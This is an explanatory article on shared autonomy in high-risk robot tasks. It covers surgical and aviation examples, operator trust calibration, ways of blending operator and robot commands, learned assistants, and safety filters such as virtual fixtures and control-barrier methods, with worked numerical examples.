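# Shared autonomy in high-risk robot tasks: safety limits and operator trust

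## What shared autonomy and calibrated trust mean

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot's software jointly determine how the robot moves. Engineers use it when the software is not dependable enough to work alone but can help a person do the job better. For example, in August 2015 the US medical regulator, the FDA (2015), cleared Mako Surgical's robot arm for total knee replacement, an operation in which a surgeon saws off the worn ends of the thighbone and shinbone and fits an artificial joint. The surgeon plans the cuts beforehand on a CT scan. In the operating room, the arm carries the saw and the surgeon moves it by hand while a camera tracks the bones. If the blade is about to leave the planned volume, the system pushes back or stops it, according to *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance*, a 2018 description of this kind of surgery.

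The surgeon is the operator, who moves that saw and chooses when to start and stop. The robot's software keeps the blade in the plane of the planned cut. The boundary is the safety limit, a condition on the robot's state or motion that must hold whatever the operator or the software commands.

In a knee robot, the limit comes from the same plan as the guidance, so if the surgeon has planned a cut at the wrong angle, the boundary holds the saw to the wrong place just as firmly. A limit also guards only against the harms its designers had in mind. The boundary restricts where the blade can go but can't stop it from shedding a tooth, and in the 89-patient study behind the FDA clearance, two patients needed a second operation to remove a saw tooth from the knee.

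### Between teleoperation and full autonomy

In direct teleoperation, a person steers a robot from a distance and the software contributes nothing of its own. A fully autonomous robot senses, plans and acts without human intervention. Shared autonomy falls between the two: an arbitration rule gives weight to both the operator's commands and the robot's. Two other arrangements also fall between them and are easily mistaken for shared autonomy.

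In supervisory control, the person sets intermediate goals, and the robot needs only enough autonomy to reach each of them unaided. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for remote robots. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, puts it at the opposite end of the range from direct control, because the person's commands and the robot's feedback both pass at a very high level. The "active" knee surgery robots described in *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty* (2023) come close to this, since they cut the bone with no real-time guidance once the surgeon has opened the knee. "Semi-active" systems, which the Mako arm resembles, need the surgeon's constant input.

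In traded control the person and the machine take turns, while in shared control both are active at once. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes an early version of this distinction by Sheridan and Verplank, who were working on undersea robots. Aviation is the best-known case of traded control. Trading lets the operator attend to something else while the machine works, but the machine must hand control back early enough for the person to take in the situation. Abbink and colleagues therefore argue that sharing does most for safety where conditions change quickly and in ways the designers did not foresee, because the person has been involved throughout. They concede that solid evidence for sharing over trading is lacking, and that researchers, themselves included, have tended to test shared control in a rather self-confirming way.

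The terms "shared control" and "shared autonomy" both come from space robotics. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) described the sort of software involved, which learned by observing the operator and then supplemented their control. "Shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later with ROTEX, a small six-axis German robot that flew on a Spacelab mission in 1993. Signals to and from the robot were delayed by five to seven seconds. According to the German Aerospace Center's *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, operators on the ground steered using a predictive computer simulation, while the robot used its own sensors for the fine movements.

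Researchers do not consistently distinguish "shared control" from "shared autonomy". *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed that in shared control the human sets the robot's level of autonomy, while in shared autonomy the robot adjusts it by itself. Five years later, Hagenow and colleagues, including Selvaggio, went back to using the terms interchangeably because they considered the ideas and the practice to overlap too much. Abbink and colleagues offer a narrower definition than either, requiring the person and robot to work within the same cycle of perceiving and acting, which rules out warning systems and traded control.

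The loose sense of shared autonomy is more useful for studying overrides. The strict definition would exclude a system that takes an aircraft's controls, flies it away from the ground and returns control to the pilot, even though trust is an especially acute problem with such a system.

### High-risk tasks

A task is high-risk when a wrong motion causes irreversible harm and there is little time to correct the motion. Often the operator's view of the scene is also delayed or poor.

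The makers of ROPA, a newer knee robot, restrict the saw's range because removed bone cannot be put back. *Evaluating the accuracy of a new robotically assisted system* (2024), a test on cadavers, describes the restriction as a way to avoid removing too much bone and accidentally damaging ligaments and other soft tissue. A knee surgeon can stop and look, but a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn, or who no longer knows which way is up, cannot use the few seconds left before the aircraft hits the ground.

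Operators often perceive a task less well from a distance. Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972), in *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation*, observed that a remote manipulator keeps its operator safe from the hazards of the site but makes control much more complicated. With ROTEX's delay, a person on the ground who tried to catch a floating object by watching it on a screen would have reached for where it had been several seconds earlier. An operator close to the work may also see less of it. *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach*, a 2026 account of surgery with the current Mako system, notes that the surgeon needs less direct sight of the knee because the arm guides the cuts, and can therefore spare more skin and soft tissue. This benefits the patient, but it also means that the surgeon depends on the boundary in a way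 that a surgeon with a wide-open knee did not.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use the word "trust" for feelings, decisions and conduct. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), whose definitions researchers still use, sets out to separate these meanings. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The most widely used definition they found came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Vulnerability is central to both definitions, so an operator with nothing at stake has no need to trust.

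Lee and See would class a willingness to be vulnerable to a machine's actions as an intention, in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behavior. For a robot's operator, the last step, from feeling or intending to acting, matters most. Trust, then, is the operator's attitude that the machine will help in a situation where its actions could also do harm. That attitude can lead to a willingness to be vulnerable. Reliance is what the operator does, whether that means leaving the machine in charge, accepting its correction, or switching it off. For example, a surgeon who feels at ease with the saw running close to a ligament, because the boundary lies in between, trusts the robot, but starts relying on it only when letting the arm stop the blade at that boundary without trying to stop it first.

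Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is too little time to engage it or because doing so takes too much effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also raise or lower reliance without changing trust. A surgeon whose hospital requires the robot may rely on it every day while distrusting it. Usage logs are therefore poor evidence of whether operators trust a system, and questionnaires about trust don't reliably predict what operators will do in an emergency.

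An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, so neither high nor low trust is good in itself. Overtrust is trust beyond the machine's reliability. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is the opposite error, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach* describes a practice closer to calibrated trust, in which the surgeon lets the boundary constrain the saw and then measures each cut with calipers before making the next. These measurements give the surgeon grounds for trusting or distrusting the arm in later operations.

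People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily more prone to overtrust it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured how complacent participants were about automation in general. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent participants detected 53.4 percent of its failures and the less complacent ones 18.7 percent. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as a sign of danger.

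Calibration on average is also not enough. Imagine an underwater robot that avoids obstacles 99 times in 100 in clear water and 60 times in 100 in silt. An operator whose trust always matches the robot's average performance will trust it too little in clear water and too much in silt. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which means that trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment and from one setting to another. They also describe functional specificity, which means that trust differs between the machine's parts and modes. A surgeon might reasonably trust the Mako arm to keep to the plan and still have doubts about the plan. In high-risk work, these finer kinds of calibration matter more than the average because a single bad moment can cause the harm.

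### Limits that operators resent and limits they forget

A safety limit complicates calibration because how it intervenes affects what the operator learns about it. Lee and See explain that operators form their trust partly by watching what a machine does and partly from what they understand of how it works and what its designers meant it for. A limit that intervenes often gives the operator plenty to watch, but if many of the interventions seem unneeded or too early, they are nuisance activations, and the operator may come to resent the limit or turn it off. A limit that intervenes only at the last possible moment avoids this resentment, but the operator may go years without seeing it work. The operator could then become careless, relying on the limit to catch mistakes without ever having had a chance to learn when it won't.

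Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe both dangers, too little trust and too much, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, an interview study of 15 test pilots who flew with automatic ground-collision avoidance on US fighters. The system takes over when a crash is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Because pilots can switch it off, the designers ranked staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding the collision. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who believes the system will always step in might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, though they did not report seeing this.

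Arithmetic shows why a designer might accept that ranking. Suppose a limit would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, the upper figure the fighter system's designers aimed for, but pilots switch it off on a third of their flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, the limit prevents about 65 of every 100. A weaker limit that prevents 80 is better if pilots never switch it off.

With a limit that prevents 98 in 100 crashes always on, careless pilots would have to get into fifty times as many potentially fatal situations to cancel its benefit. With a limit that prevents only half of all crashes, twice as many would be enough. A very reliable limit can therefore offset a good deal of carelessness if it works as well in reckless flying as in ordinary flying. That is a big assumption, because careless operators are likely to take the machine into conditions in which nobody tested it.

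Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of the question of whether operators behave in these ways. Formal models show when an operator ought to rely on a machine, given how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. Controlled experiments can show whether changing the way a limit intervenes changes what people do, but they are usually small and short. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues found 41 with fewer than two participants and a median of ten in studies with more than two, and most experiments lasted under an hour. Only field studies of deployed systems can show whether operators still leave a limit switched on after months of use. Clinical trials measure whether patients do better, and in interviews surgeons explain why they rely on a robot or work around it. Accident investigators can reconstruct minute by minute how reliance went wrong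 in one case, but because they start from failures, they cannot tell how often the same reliance did no harm.

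## How operator and robot commands are combined

A shared-autonomy system turns the operator's input into motion many times a second. On each pass, the software reads the input, infers the operator's goal and computes the command it would use to reach that goal by itself. An arbitration rule combines this command with the operator's, and the motors execute the result. The next pass starts from the arm's new position.

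Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested such a loop on a robot arm that feeds people. Able-bodied volunteers used a joystick to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The fork could move in three directions and turn about three axes, but the joystick controlled only two of these six motions at a time, so they had to press a button to switch between pairs. The joystick input therefore showed only part of what a volunteer wanted at any moment, and the software had to infer the rest.

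### Inferring the goal

The simplest method is to assume that the operator wants the object closest to the robot's hand. It fails when the operator reaches past one object to get to another. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, described a better method, which uses the whole path the operator has steered so far. It assumes that people take fairly efficient routes, so a goal becomes less likely the bigger the detour the operator would be making to reach it. In a simple form,

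P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−detour to G)

where P(G) is the probability of goal G before the operator moves. The detour is the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way on to G, minus the cheapest direct route from the start to G.

Suppose that each meter of a route adds a penalty of ten units. The robot's hand starts 0.3 m from a cup and 0.7 m from a bottle. After the operator has steered the hand 0.3 m, the cup is 0.2 m away and the bottle 0.4 m. Going to the cup this way would mean a detour of 0.2 m, or two units, while the bottle lies straight ahead. If both were equally likely targets at first, the bottle now has a probability of 88 percent, even though the cup is closer.

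Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to the recorded movements of eight people steering an arm, and the path-based method picked the right object for more of each movement. The target was always the farther of two objects, which is the worst case for the closest-object method, but they estimated that the path-based method would have done better even without this disadvantage. It still makes mistakes because people don't always move efficiently. For example, some of the eight moved the arm one joint at a time.

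The software also has to avoid treating its own behavior as evidence of the operator's goal. Once it starts helping, the arm moves toward whichever goal the software has predicted, and counting that motion as evidence would keep raising the probability assigned to the first guess. Javdani and colleagues therefore updated the probabilities using only the operator's inputs.

Once the software has a goal, it plans its own path there. A goal such as grasping a ball usually allows many hand positions (16 in one example), and the software can choose whichever is easiest to reach. Its plan need not resemble the operator's joystick movements, because the assistance is meant to make up for a clumsy interface.

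### Blending and the choice of α

Researchers often combine the two commands by linear blending, for which the standard reference is Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

Input blending combines the operator's and robot's commands using a weight α, which runs from 0, where the operator has direct control, to 1, where the robot acts alone. If the operator commands 10 cm/s to the left, the robot commands 10 cm/s forward, and α is 0.3, the robot's hand moves left at 7 cm/s and forward at 3 cm/s. About one in six of the papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed used input blending.

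The formula doesn't specify α, and computing it is usually the challenging part, according to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022). The right value depends on the task, the operator's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is.

One approach is to raise α with the software's confidence in the inferred goal. In their 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence as c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 m, confidence is 0.2 at 0.4 m from the goal and 0.8 at 0.1 m. They compared a "timid" rule, which raised α gradually with confidence and never gave the robot full control, with an "aggressive" rule, which handed over control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

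The aggressive rule saved time on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal and lost time when it had the wrong one. By the study's estimate, the rule was faster overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16 percent of cases, which implies that a mistake lost about five times as much time as a success saved. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only eight participants, all students. But the imbalance is a good reason to be cautious with α, especially where a wrong motion can cause harm.

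*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers the probability of each goal from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, then measures confidence by the entropy of those probabilities, which is how spread out they are. This is a less crude measure than the distance to one predicted goal. The entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely objects and about 0.53 bits for the 88 percent bottle and 12 percent cup. The method cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61 percent and the operator's input by at least 60 percent compared with two other shared-autonomy methods.

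The software can also set α from how much the two commands disagree, without calculating the probability of any goal. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. It sets α = 1/(1 + e^(−6·cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the operator's command and the model's. When the commands point the same way, the model's command gets almost all the weight. At a right angle they get equal weight, and when they point in opposite directions the operator's command gets almost all of it.

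Setting α from disagreement makes it easy for an operator to correct a robot that is heading for the wrong object, because pushing against it is enough to regain control. But the rule treats every disagreement as the robot's mistake, so a tired operator who steers toward a hazard while the robot steers away also gets nearly full control. The rule therefore suits tasks where the operator reliably knows best, but assuming this is risky in the tasks that most need a safety limit.

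Bowman and Zhang argue in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation* that using a single weight, α, for all six motions of a robot's hand gives the robot too much control over some motions and too little over others. They set a separate weight for each, so that a robot could, for instance, do most of the turning while the operator decides where the hand goes.

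### Helping before the goal is clear

A drawback of blending by confidence is that the robot does little until it is fairly sure of the goal. In the feeding experiment, one such method assisted for only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then, the volunteers had already done most of the slow work of turning the fork and bringing it near the plate.

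Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed an alternative that doesn't need to settle on a goal. It treats the goal as a hidden fact about the world, keeps a probability for each possibility, and updates these by Bayes' rule as the operator moves. The robot then chooses the action that is best on average over the possible goals. Formally, it picks the action a that minimizes

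Σ_g p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

where p(g) is the current probability of goal g, x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and u is the operator's input. Q_g is the expected total cost of getting to g if the robot takes action a now.

For example, a robot may not know which of two cups the operator wants. Both are 1 m ahead of its hand, one 0.3 m to the left and the other 0.3 m to the right. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings the hand about 9.5 cm closer to either cup. Moving 10 cm directly toward the left cup brings the hand 10 cm closer to the intended cup if the operator wants the left one, but only 8.2 cm closer otherwise. At even odds that averages 9.1 cm, so going straight ahead is better than heading for one cup or standing still until the robot is confident. Once the left cup is 90 percent likely, heading directly for it is better because it gains 9.8 cm on average.

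Finding the exact best action is too hard when the robot's hand can move continuously, so the method uses an approximation called hindsight optimization. This approximation assumes the robot will learn the true goal immediately after the next step. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the operator wants, but Javdani and colleagues considered this acceptable because the operator keeps providing information anyway. The approximation was fast enough to update the assistance 50 times a second.

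In the feeding experiment, the hidden-goal method was faster than both blending and direct teleoperation, and volunteers more often got the bite they wanted. Blending was not significantly faster than direct teleoperation. In an easier grasping experiment with ten users, the hidden-goal method again saved time and joystick movement, although the users felt less in control.

### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

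Averaging two commands can cause a collision that neither would have caused alone. For example, on a floor plan marked in meters, a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and a round pillar with a radius of 0.2 m is centered at (1, 0). The operator aims at (1, 0.4), to the left of the pillar, and the robot aims at (1, −0.4), to the right. Both targets are 0.2 m from the pillar's surface, and the straight path to each is clear. Averaging the targets sends the hand toward (1, 0), the center of the pillar.

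The blended aim point is (1, 0.4 − 0.8α). It lies inside the pillar when 0.4 − 0.8α is between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning α is between 0.25 and 0.75. With equal weights, the hand heads for the pillar's center.

Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one if the safe region is not convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For any α, the blended point lies on the line between the operator's point and the robot's, so in a convex region two safe points always give a safe blend. The free space around a pillar is not convex, because a line from one side to the other can pass through the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the same objection to linear blending in general.

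Adjusting α to the disagreement doesn't reliably help. If the hand has stopped at (0.6, 0), just in front of the pillar, the directions to the two aim points form a right angle. The rule in *SAPS* then sets α to 0.5 and sends the hand straight into the pillar. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blended commands can cause collisions of this kind, but say the operator can back the robot out by steering directly against it.

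The hidden-goal method could in principle avoid the pillar, because it scores actions by their consequences, and a collision scores badly whatever the operator's goal. The version used in the experiments lacked this protection because it scored actions only by distance to the target. Another option is to combine the inputs earlier. In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, Jiang et al. had a wheelchair combine its own input with the user's when choosing where to go next, instead of averaging motor commands, and found that this made the wheelchair more responsive to its user.

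The system has to check the blended command. Checking the operator's and robot's commands separately would not have prevented the collision, because both would have passed. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore put their safety filter after the blend, where the software converts the hand's target position into joint angles.

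### Learned assistants

The methods described so far mostly rely on a list of possible goals and a hand-written cost function for reaching them. Researchers have recently started to replace both with neural networks trained on data. Only three of the papers that Hagenow and colleagues counted used large language models, and all three were from 2024.

A diffusion model, one kind of learned assistant, learns to turn random noise into realistic examples (here, competent robot motions) by removing the noise in small steps. In *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda and colleagues, 2023), the software adds some noise to the operator's command and the model then removes it. The resulting command is close to the original but more like the motions the model has learned. More noise gives the model more influence, so the amount of noise serves the same purpose as α. Removing the noise step by step is slow,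 so later work has used related, faster models called consistency models to keep up with an operator in real time.

Other researchers have kept the old formula and replaced only the robot's side of it. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the operator's corrections with a learned policy's commands, without any list of goals, then trains the policy further on the blended motions. *SAPS* leaves its vision-language-action model unchanged and lets the model act alone whenever the operator isn't steering. Zhou and colleagues compared three arbitration rules for when the operator is steering, with 14 users in simulation and 13 on a real arm.

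| Control method | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend (α = 0.5) | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| α set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Operator takes over completely (α = 0) | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, operators succeeded roughly twice as often with help from a model that almost always failed by itself. In simulation, giving the operator's and the model's commands equal weight was no better than direct teleoperation, probably because one task required the operator to keep moving against the model, and half the weight was not enough for that.

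These results also show that sharing control can mislead operators about how reliable the model is. On the real arm, an operator who judged the model by its success rate under shared control would put its reliability at around 70 percent, but alone it would succeed about one time in twelve. To calibrate their trust, operators need to see what the robot would have done without them, which a blended motion doesn't show.

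Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can help infer what the operator wants. Someone steering a jar of pasta between a laptop and a cooking pot presumably wants the pot, even if the laptop is closer. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this kind of inference while the operator steers. One model lists the plausible actions in the scene, and another picks the most likely one from the operator's recent movements. The system runs the second model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough answers agree. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself and then hands back control, so this is traded control rather than blending.

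Thirteen people used Casper to steer a mobile robot through multi-step tasks. They succeeded 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent by direct teleoperation without assistance. Two older methods of inferring goals had success rates of only 40.3 and 45.0 percent. In a separate test, the older methods would have poured pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box.

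Requiring agreement between repeated runs of the same model reduced Casper's false predictions, but the runs can all make the same mistake. The operator's confirmation is then the only safeguard, and it works only if the operator listens to each suggestion before accepting it. Operators become less likely to do this the more often the suggestions are right.

A learned assistant can also warn of likely failures. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value function to estimate how well the task will turn out if the operator continues with the current command. They labeled every moment in successful recordings +1 and in failed ones −1. While the score stays above a threshold, the operator feels no assistance. As it falls below, the control arms in the operator's hands push with growing force toward a motion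 predicted to succeed, but the operator can still push back. In tests on delicate two-handed tasks, this assistance raised success rates and reduced the operators' workload.

The training deliberately lowers the score of any action that is rare in the recordings. This prevents unwarranted high scores for actions the recordings don't cover, but it also means that a low score can indicate either danger or unfamiliarity. An expert who tries an unusual but sound technique may feel the same resistance as a novice about to jam a part, which the expert would consider a nuisance activation.

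*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits its learned "copilot" to adding small corrections to the operator's commands, without inferring a goal. The team trained the copilot in simulation with a simulated operator built from less than five minutes of real teleoperation. In tests with 16 people on tasks such as fitting gears and threading nuts, it helped novices succeed more often and experienced operators work faster.

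None of these systems guarantees that a command is safe. Learned models often fail in situations that differ from their training data. In one simulated task in *SAPS*, moving an object 0.15 m or more from its usual place cut the model's success rate to 22.9 percent. Zhou, Yang and colleagues also warn that blending can fail when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. Sha and colleagues point out that blending an operator's command with a policy's command may not produce a motion that resembles any the policy has learned, so a model's good record on its own doesn't show that the blended command is safe.

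If the assistant keeps learning from its operator, testing it once is not enough. Hagenow and colleagues list safety during learning as an unsolved problem, because a robot has to try new things to learn and tight restrictions can stop it from adapting. Even a warning score that misjudged only one command in 100 would be wrong every five seconds on average at 20 commands a second. To keep the hand out of the pillar on every command, the system needs a rule based on the measured distance to the pillar.

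## How safety limits bound both the operator and the robot

A designer can program a limit on how close a robot may come to an obstacle as a soft penalty or a hard constraint. With a soft penalty, the software trades off distance from the obstacle against finishing the task, so it may still choose a command that breaks the limit. A hard constraint rules out every such command, whether it comes from the operator or the assistant.

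Suppose an operator steers a surgical tool toward a target 4 mm beyond the wall of a blood vessel, which the tool must not enter. The software picks the stopping point that minimizes the squared distance from the target plus the squared depth of the tool inside a 5 mm buffer around the vessel. With equal weights on the two terms, the tool stops 0.5 mm short of the wall. If the designer doubles the weight on reaching the target, the tool goes 1 mm into the vessel. Even with equal weights, the tool goes 2.5 mm into the vessel if the operator moves the target to 10 mm beyond the wall. A constraint that keeps the tool out of the vessel would stop it at the wall every time.

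Designers still use penalties, partly because they always leave the software a command it can choose. A constraint can rule out every command that makes progress, for instance when a gap is narrower than the tool plus its required clearance. The robot then has to relax the constraint or deviate far from the operator's command.

### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a boundary or guide that exists only in software but that the operator can feel. Rosenberg described the idea for remotely operated robots in a 1993 paper, which is still cited in recent work such as *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026). A guiding fixture pulls the tool along a path, as a ruler guides a pencil. For example, *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) proposed a guidance cylinder to help surgeons loop the thread when stitching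 inside a child's body. A forbidding fixture, such as the boundary around a planned knee cut, keeps the tool out of a region.

Keeping a tool out of forbidden regions can reduce its accuracy. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) compared five settings in which a robot tried to follow a prescribed path near a forbidden plane and cylinder. With no constraints, the robot followed the path closely but crossed every boundary. In each of three intermediate settings, it crossed at least one. It avoided all collisions in only one setting, where it no longer kept close to the path.

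*A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* (Abayazid, 2026) describes how a control handle can make an operator feel such a boundary. Motors can push back against the hand, while brakes can only resist its movement. The software typically updates the force 500 to 1,000 times a second. It commonly simulates the boundary as a stiff spring, so the operator can get further past it by pushing harder. At a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter, a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water, moves the handle 5 mm past the boundary.

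In teleoperation, the software can hold the tool at the boundary even if the surgeon moves the handle past it, because no mechanical link connects the two. When the surgeon moves the arm directly by hand, the tool moves with the hand, so resistance from the arm discourages crossing the boundary but doesn't prevent it. Enforcing a strict limit then also requires stopping the saw.

A boundary that the operator feels through force feedback becomes even softer when the connection is slow. According to *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review of remotely operated robots, engineers typically add damping to keep force feedback stable under delay, and this damping makes contact harder for the operator to feel.

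### The safe set

A tool that takes time to stop needs more than a boundary in space. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently satisfies the rules, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep satisfying them. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds whatever the driver does.

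For a tool moving straight at a vessel, the state consists of the tool's distance d from the vessel and its speed v. If the robot can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the state is safe when d is at least v²/(2a). If the robot brakes at 500 mm/s², a tool moving at 50 mm/s needs 2.5 mm to stop, and one moving at 100 mm/s needs 10 mm.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, applied the same idea to a car-racing simulator in which software could correct the driver. They start from a safety margin g(x), which is negative if the system has already failed in state x. In the race, g is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. Two functions then look ahead:

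Q(x, u) = min{g(x), V(x′)}

V(x) = max_u Q(x, u)

where x′ is the state one step after command u. Q(x, u) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it carries out u now and the best possible commands afterward. V(x) is the smallest margin it will ever have if it also does the best thing now. The safe set is every state in which V is zero or more.

A tool 10 mm from the vessel and moving toward it at 50 mm/s has a margin g of 10 mm, but its V is only 7.5 mm because it would get that close even with the hardest braking. At 2 mm and the same speed, g is still positive, but V is −0.5 mm, which means the tool can no longer avoid hitting the vessel.

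V depends on what the machine can do, not on who is commanding it. A filter that uses V can therefore limit commands from a surgeon, a path planner or a neural network in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller it checks. This is useful with learned assistants, which are often too complex to prove safe directly.

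However, V is hard to compute. Exact methods can typically handle at most six continuous variables, but the racing software used 133 numbers to describe each situation. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate Q, which took more than three weeks.

Many systems avoid computing V for every state by simulating a fallback maneuver from the current one. The software checks that the maneuver breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. A robot arm can often end at rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft might end by circling. Errors in the starting state or the model can affect the prediction more as the simulated maneuver gets longer.

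### Two ways to correct a command

A last-resort filter leaves the operator alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over completely:

u = u_human, if V(x) > 0

u = the command with the highest Q(x, u), otherwise

In shared autonomy, u_human can represent whatever command reaches the filter, including a blend of the operator's and the robot's commands. The operator has complete freedom inside the safe set. At its edge, the fallback replaces the whole command, including any harmless part.

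The filter checks the state only at intervals, so engineers must make it switch to the fallback slightly before the state reaches the edge of the safe set. At 100 checks a second, a tool moving at 50 mm/s covers half a millimeter between checks. The filter may also switch on and off repeatedly, as the fallback brings the system back inside the safe set and the operator pushes it out again. This can wear out motors and feel rough. One remedy is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until a separate release condition is met. The collision-avoidance system on US fighters does this.

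A barrier filter corrects commands gradually. Oh and colleagues define theirs as the command u that solves this problem:

minimize ‖u_human − u‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

Here ‖u_human − u‖ is the size of the change to the operator's command, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the smallest fraction of V that must remain after each step. If V is 10 mm and γ is 0.9, V must be at least 9 mm after one step and 8.1 mm after two. After k steps, V is at least γᵏ times its starting value, and this bound is never negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) includes a short proof along these lines. Inside the safe set, the filter can always find an allowed command because the fallback's Q equals V, which is at least γV.

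For example, suppose an operator commands the tool to move at 30 mm/s toward a vessel and 40 mm/s along it, at a point where the filter allows only 20 mm/s toward it. The closest allowed command is 20 mm/s toward the vessel and 40 mm/s along it, so the operator loses only the 10 mm/s that was unsafe.

In practice, the filter in the racing simulator is less selective. The learned Q is imperfect, and when Oh and colleagues let the filter search all possible commands, its safety record was unsatisfactory. They instead had it test 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback, and choose the passing command closest to the driver's. If the surgical tool's fallback were a complete stop, this method would allow 20 mm/s toward the vessel and only about 27 mm/s along it.

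A larger γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, but it also changes the operator's commands more. With γ at 0, the operator can use up all of V in a single step, so the filter intervenes about as late as a last-resort filter, but it still makes only the smallest correction needed. Oh and colleagues compared ten values from 0 to 0.9, running an automated driver for ten minutes at each. They chose 0.7 for their trials with people, as a compromise between smooth motion and leaving the driver in control.

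A γ of 0.7 is a looser limit than it may look. The simulator's filter ran 30 times a second, so it would let V fall by more than half in two steps, or 67 milliseconds. The same γ would give a different filter on a robot with a different update rate. In theory, γ does not affect whether the system stays safe, but it can matter a great deal once measurements are wrong or late.

### A tool approaching a blood vessel

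Suppose an operator drives a tool straight at a blood vessel at 50 mm/s. A barrier filter limits the tool's speed toward the vessel, in mm/s, to twice its distance from the vessel in mm. This is a simple form of the condition Q ≥ γV, with distance in place of V and γ = 0.98 at 100 steps per second. Distance can replace V here because the rule never requires the tool to slow by more than 100 mm/s², a fifth of what its brakes can do. A last-resort filter would instead brake at the full 500 mm/s².

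| Distance to the vessel | Speed with the barrier filter | Speed with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 50 mm/s, filter starts to act | 50 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 50 mm/s |
| 2.5 mm | 5 mm/s | 50 mm/s, filter starts to brake |
| 2 mm | 4 mm/s | 45 mm/s |

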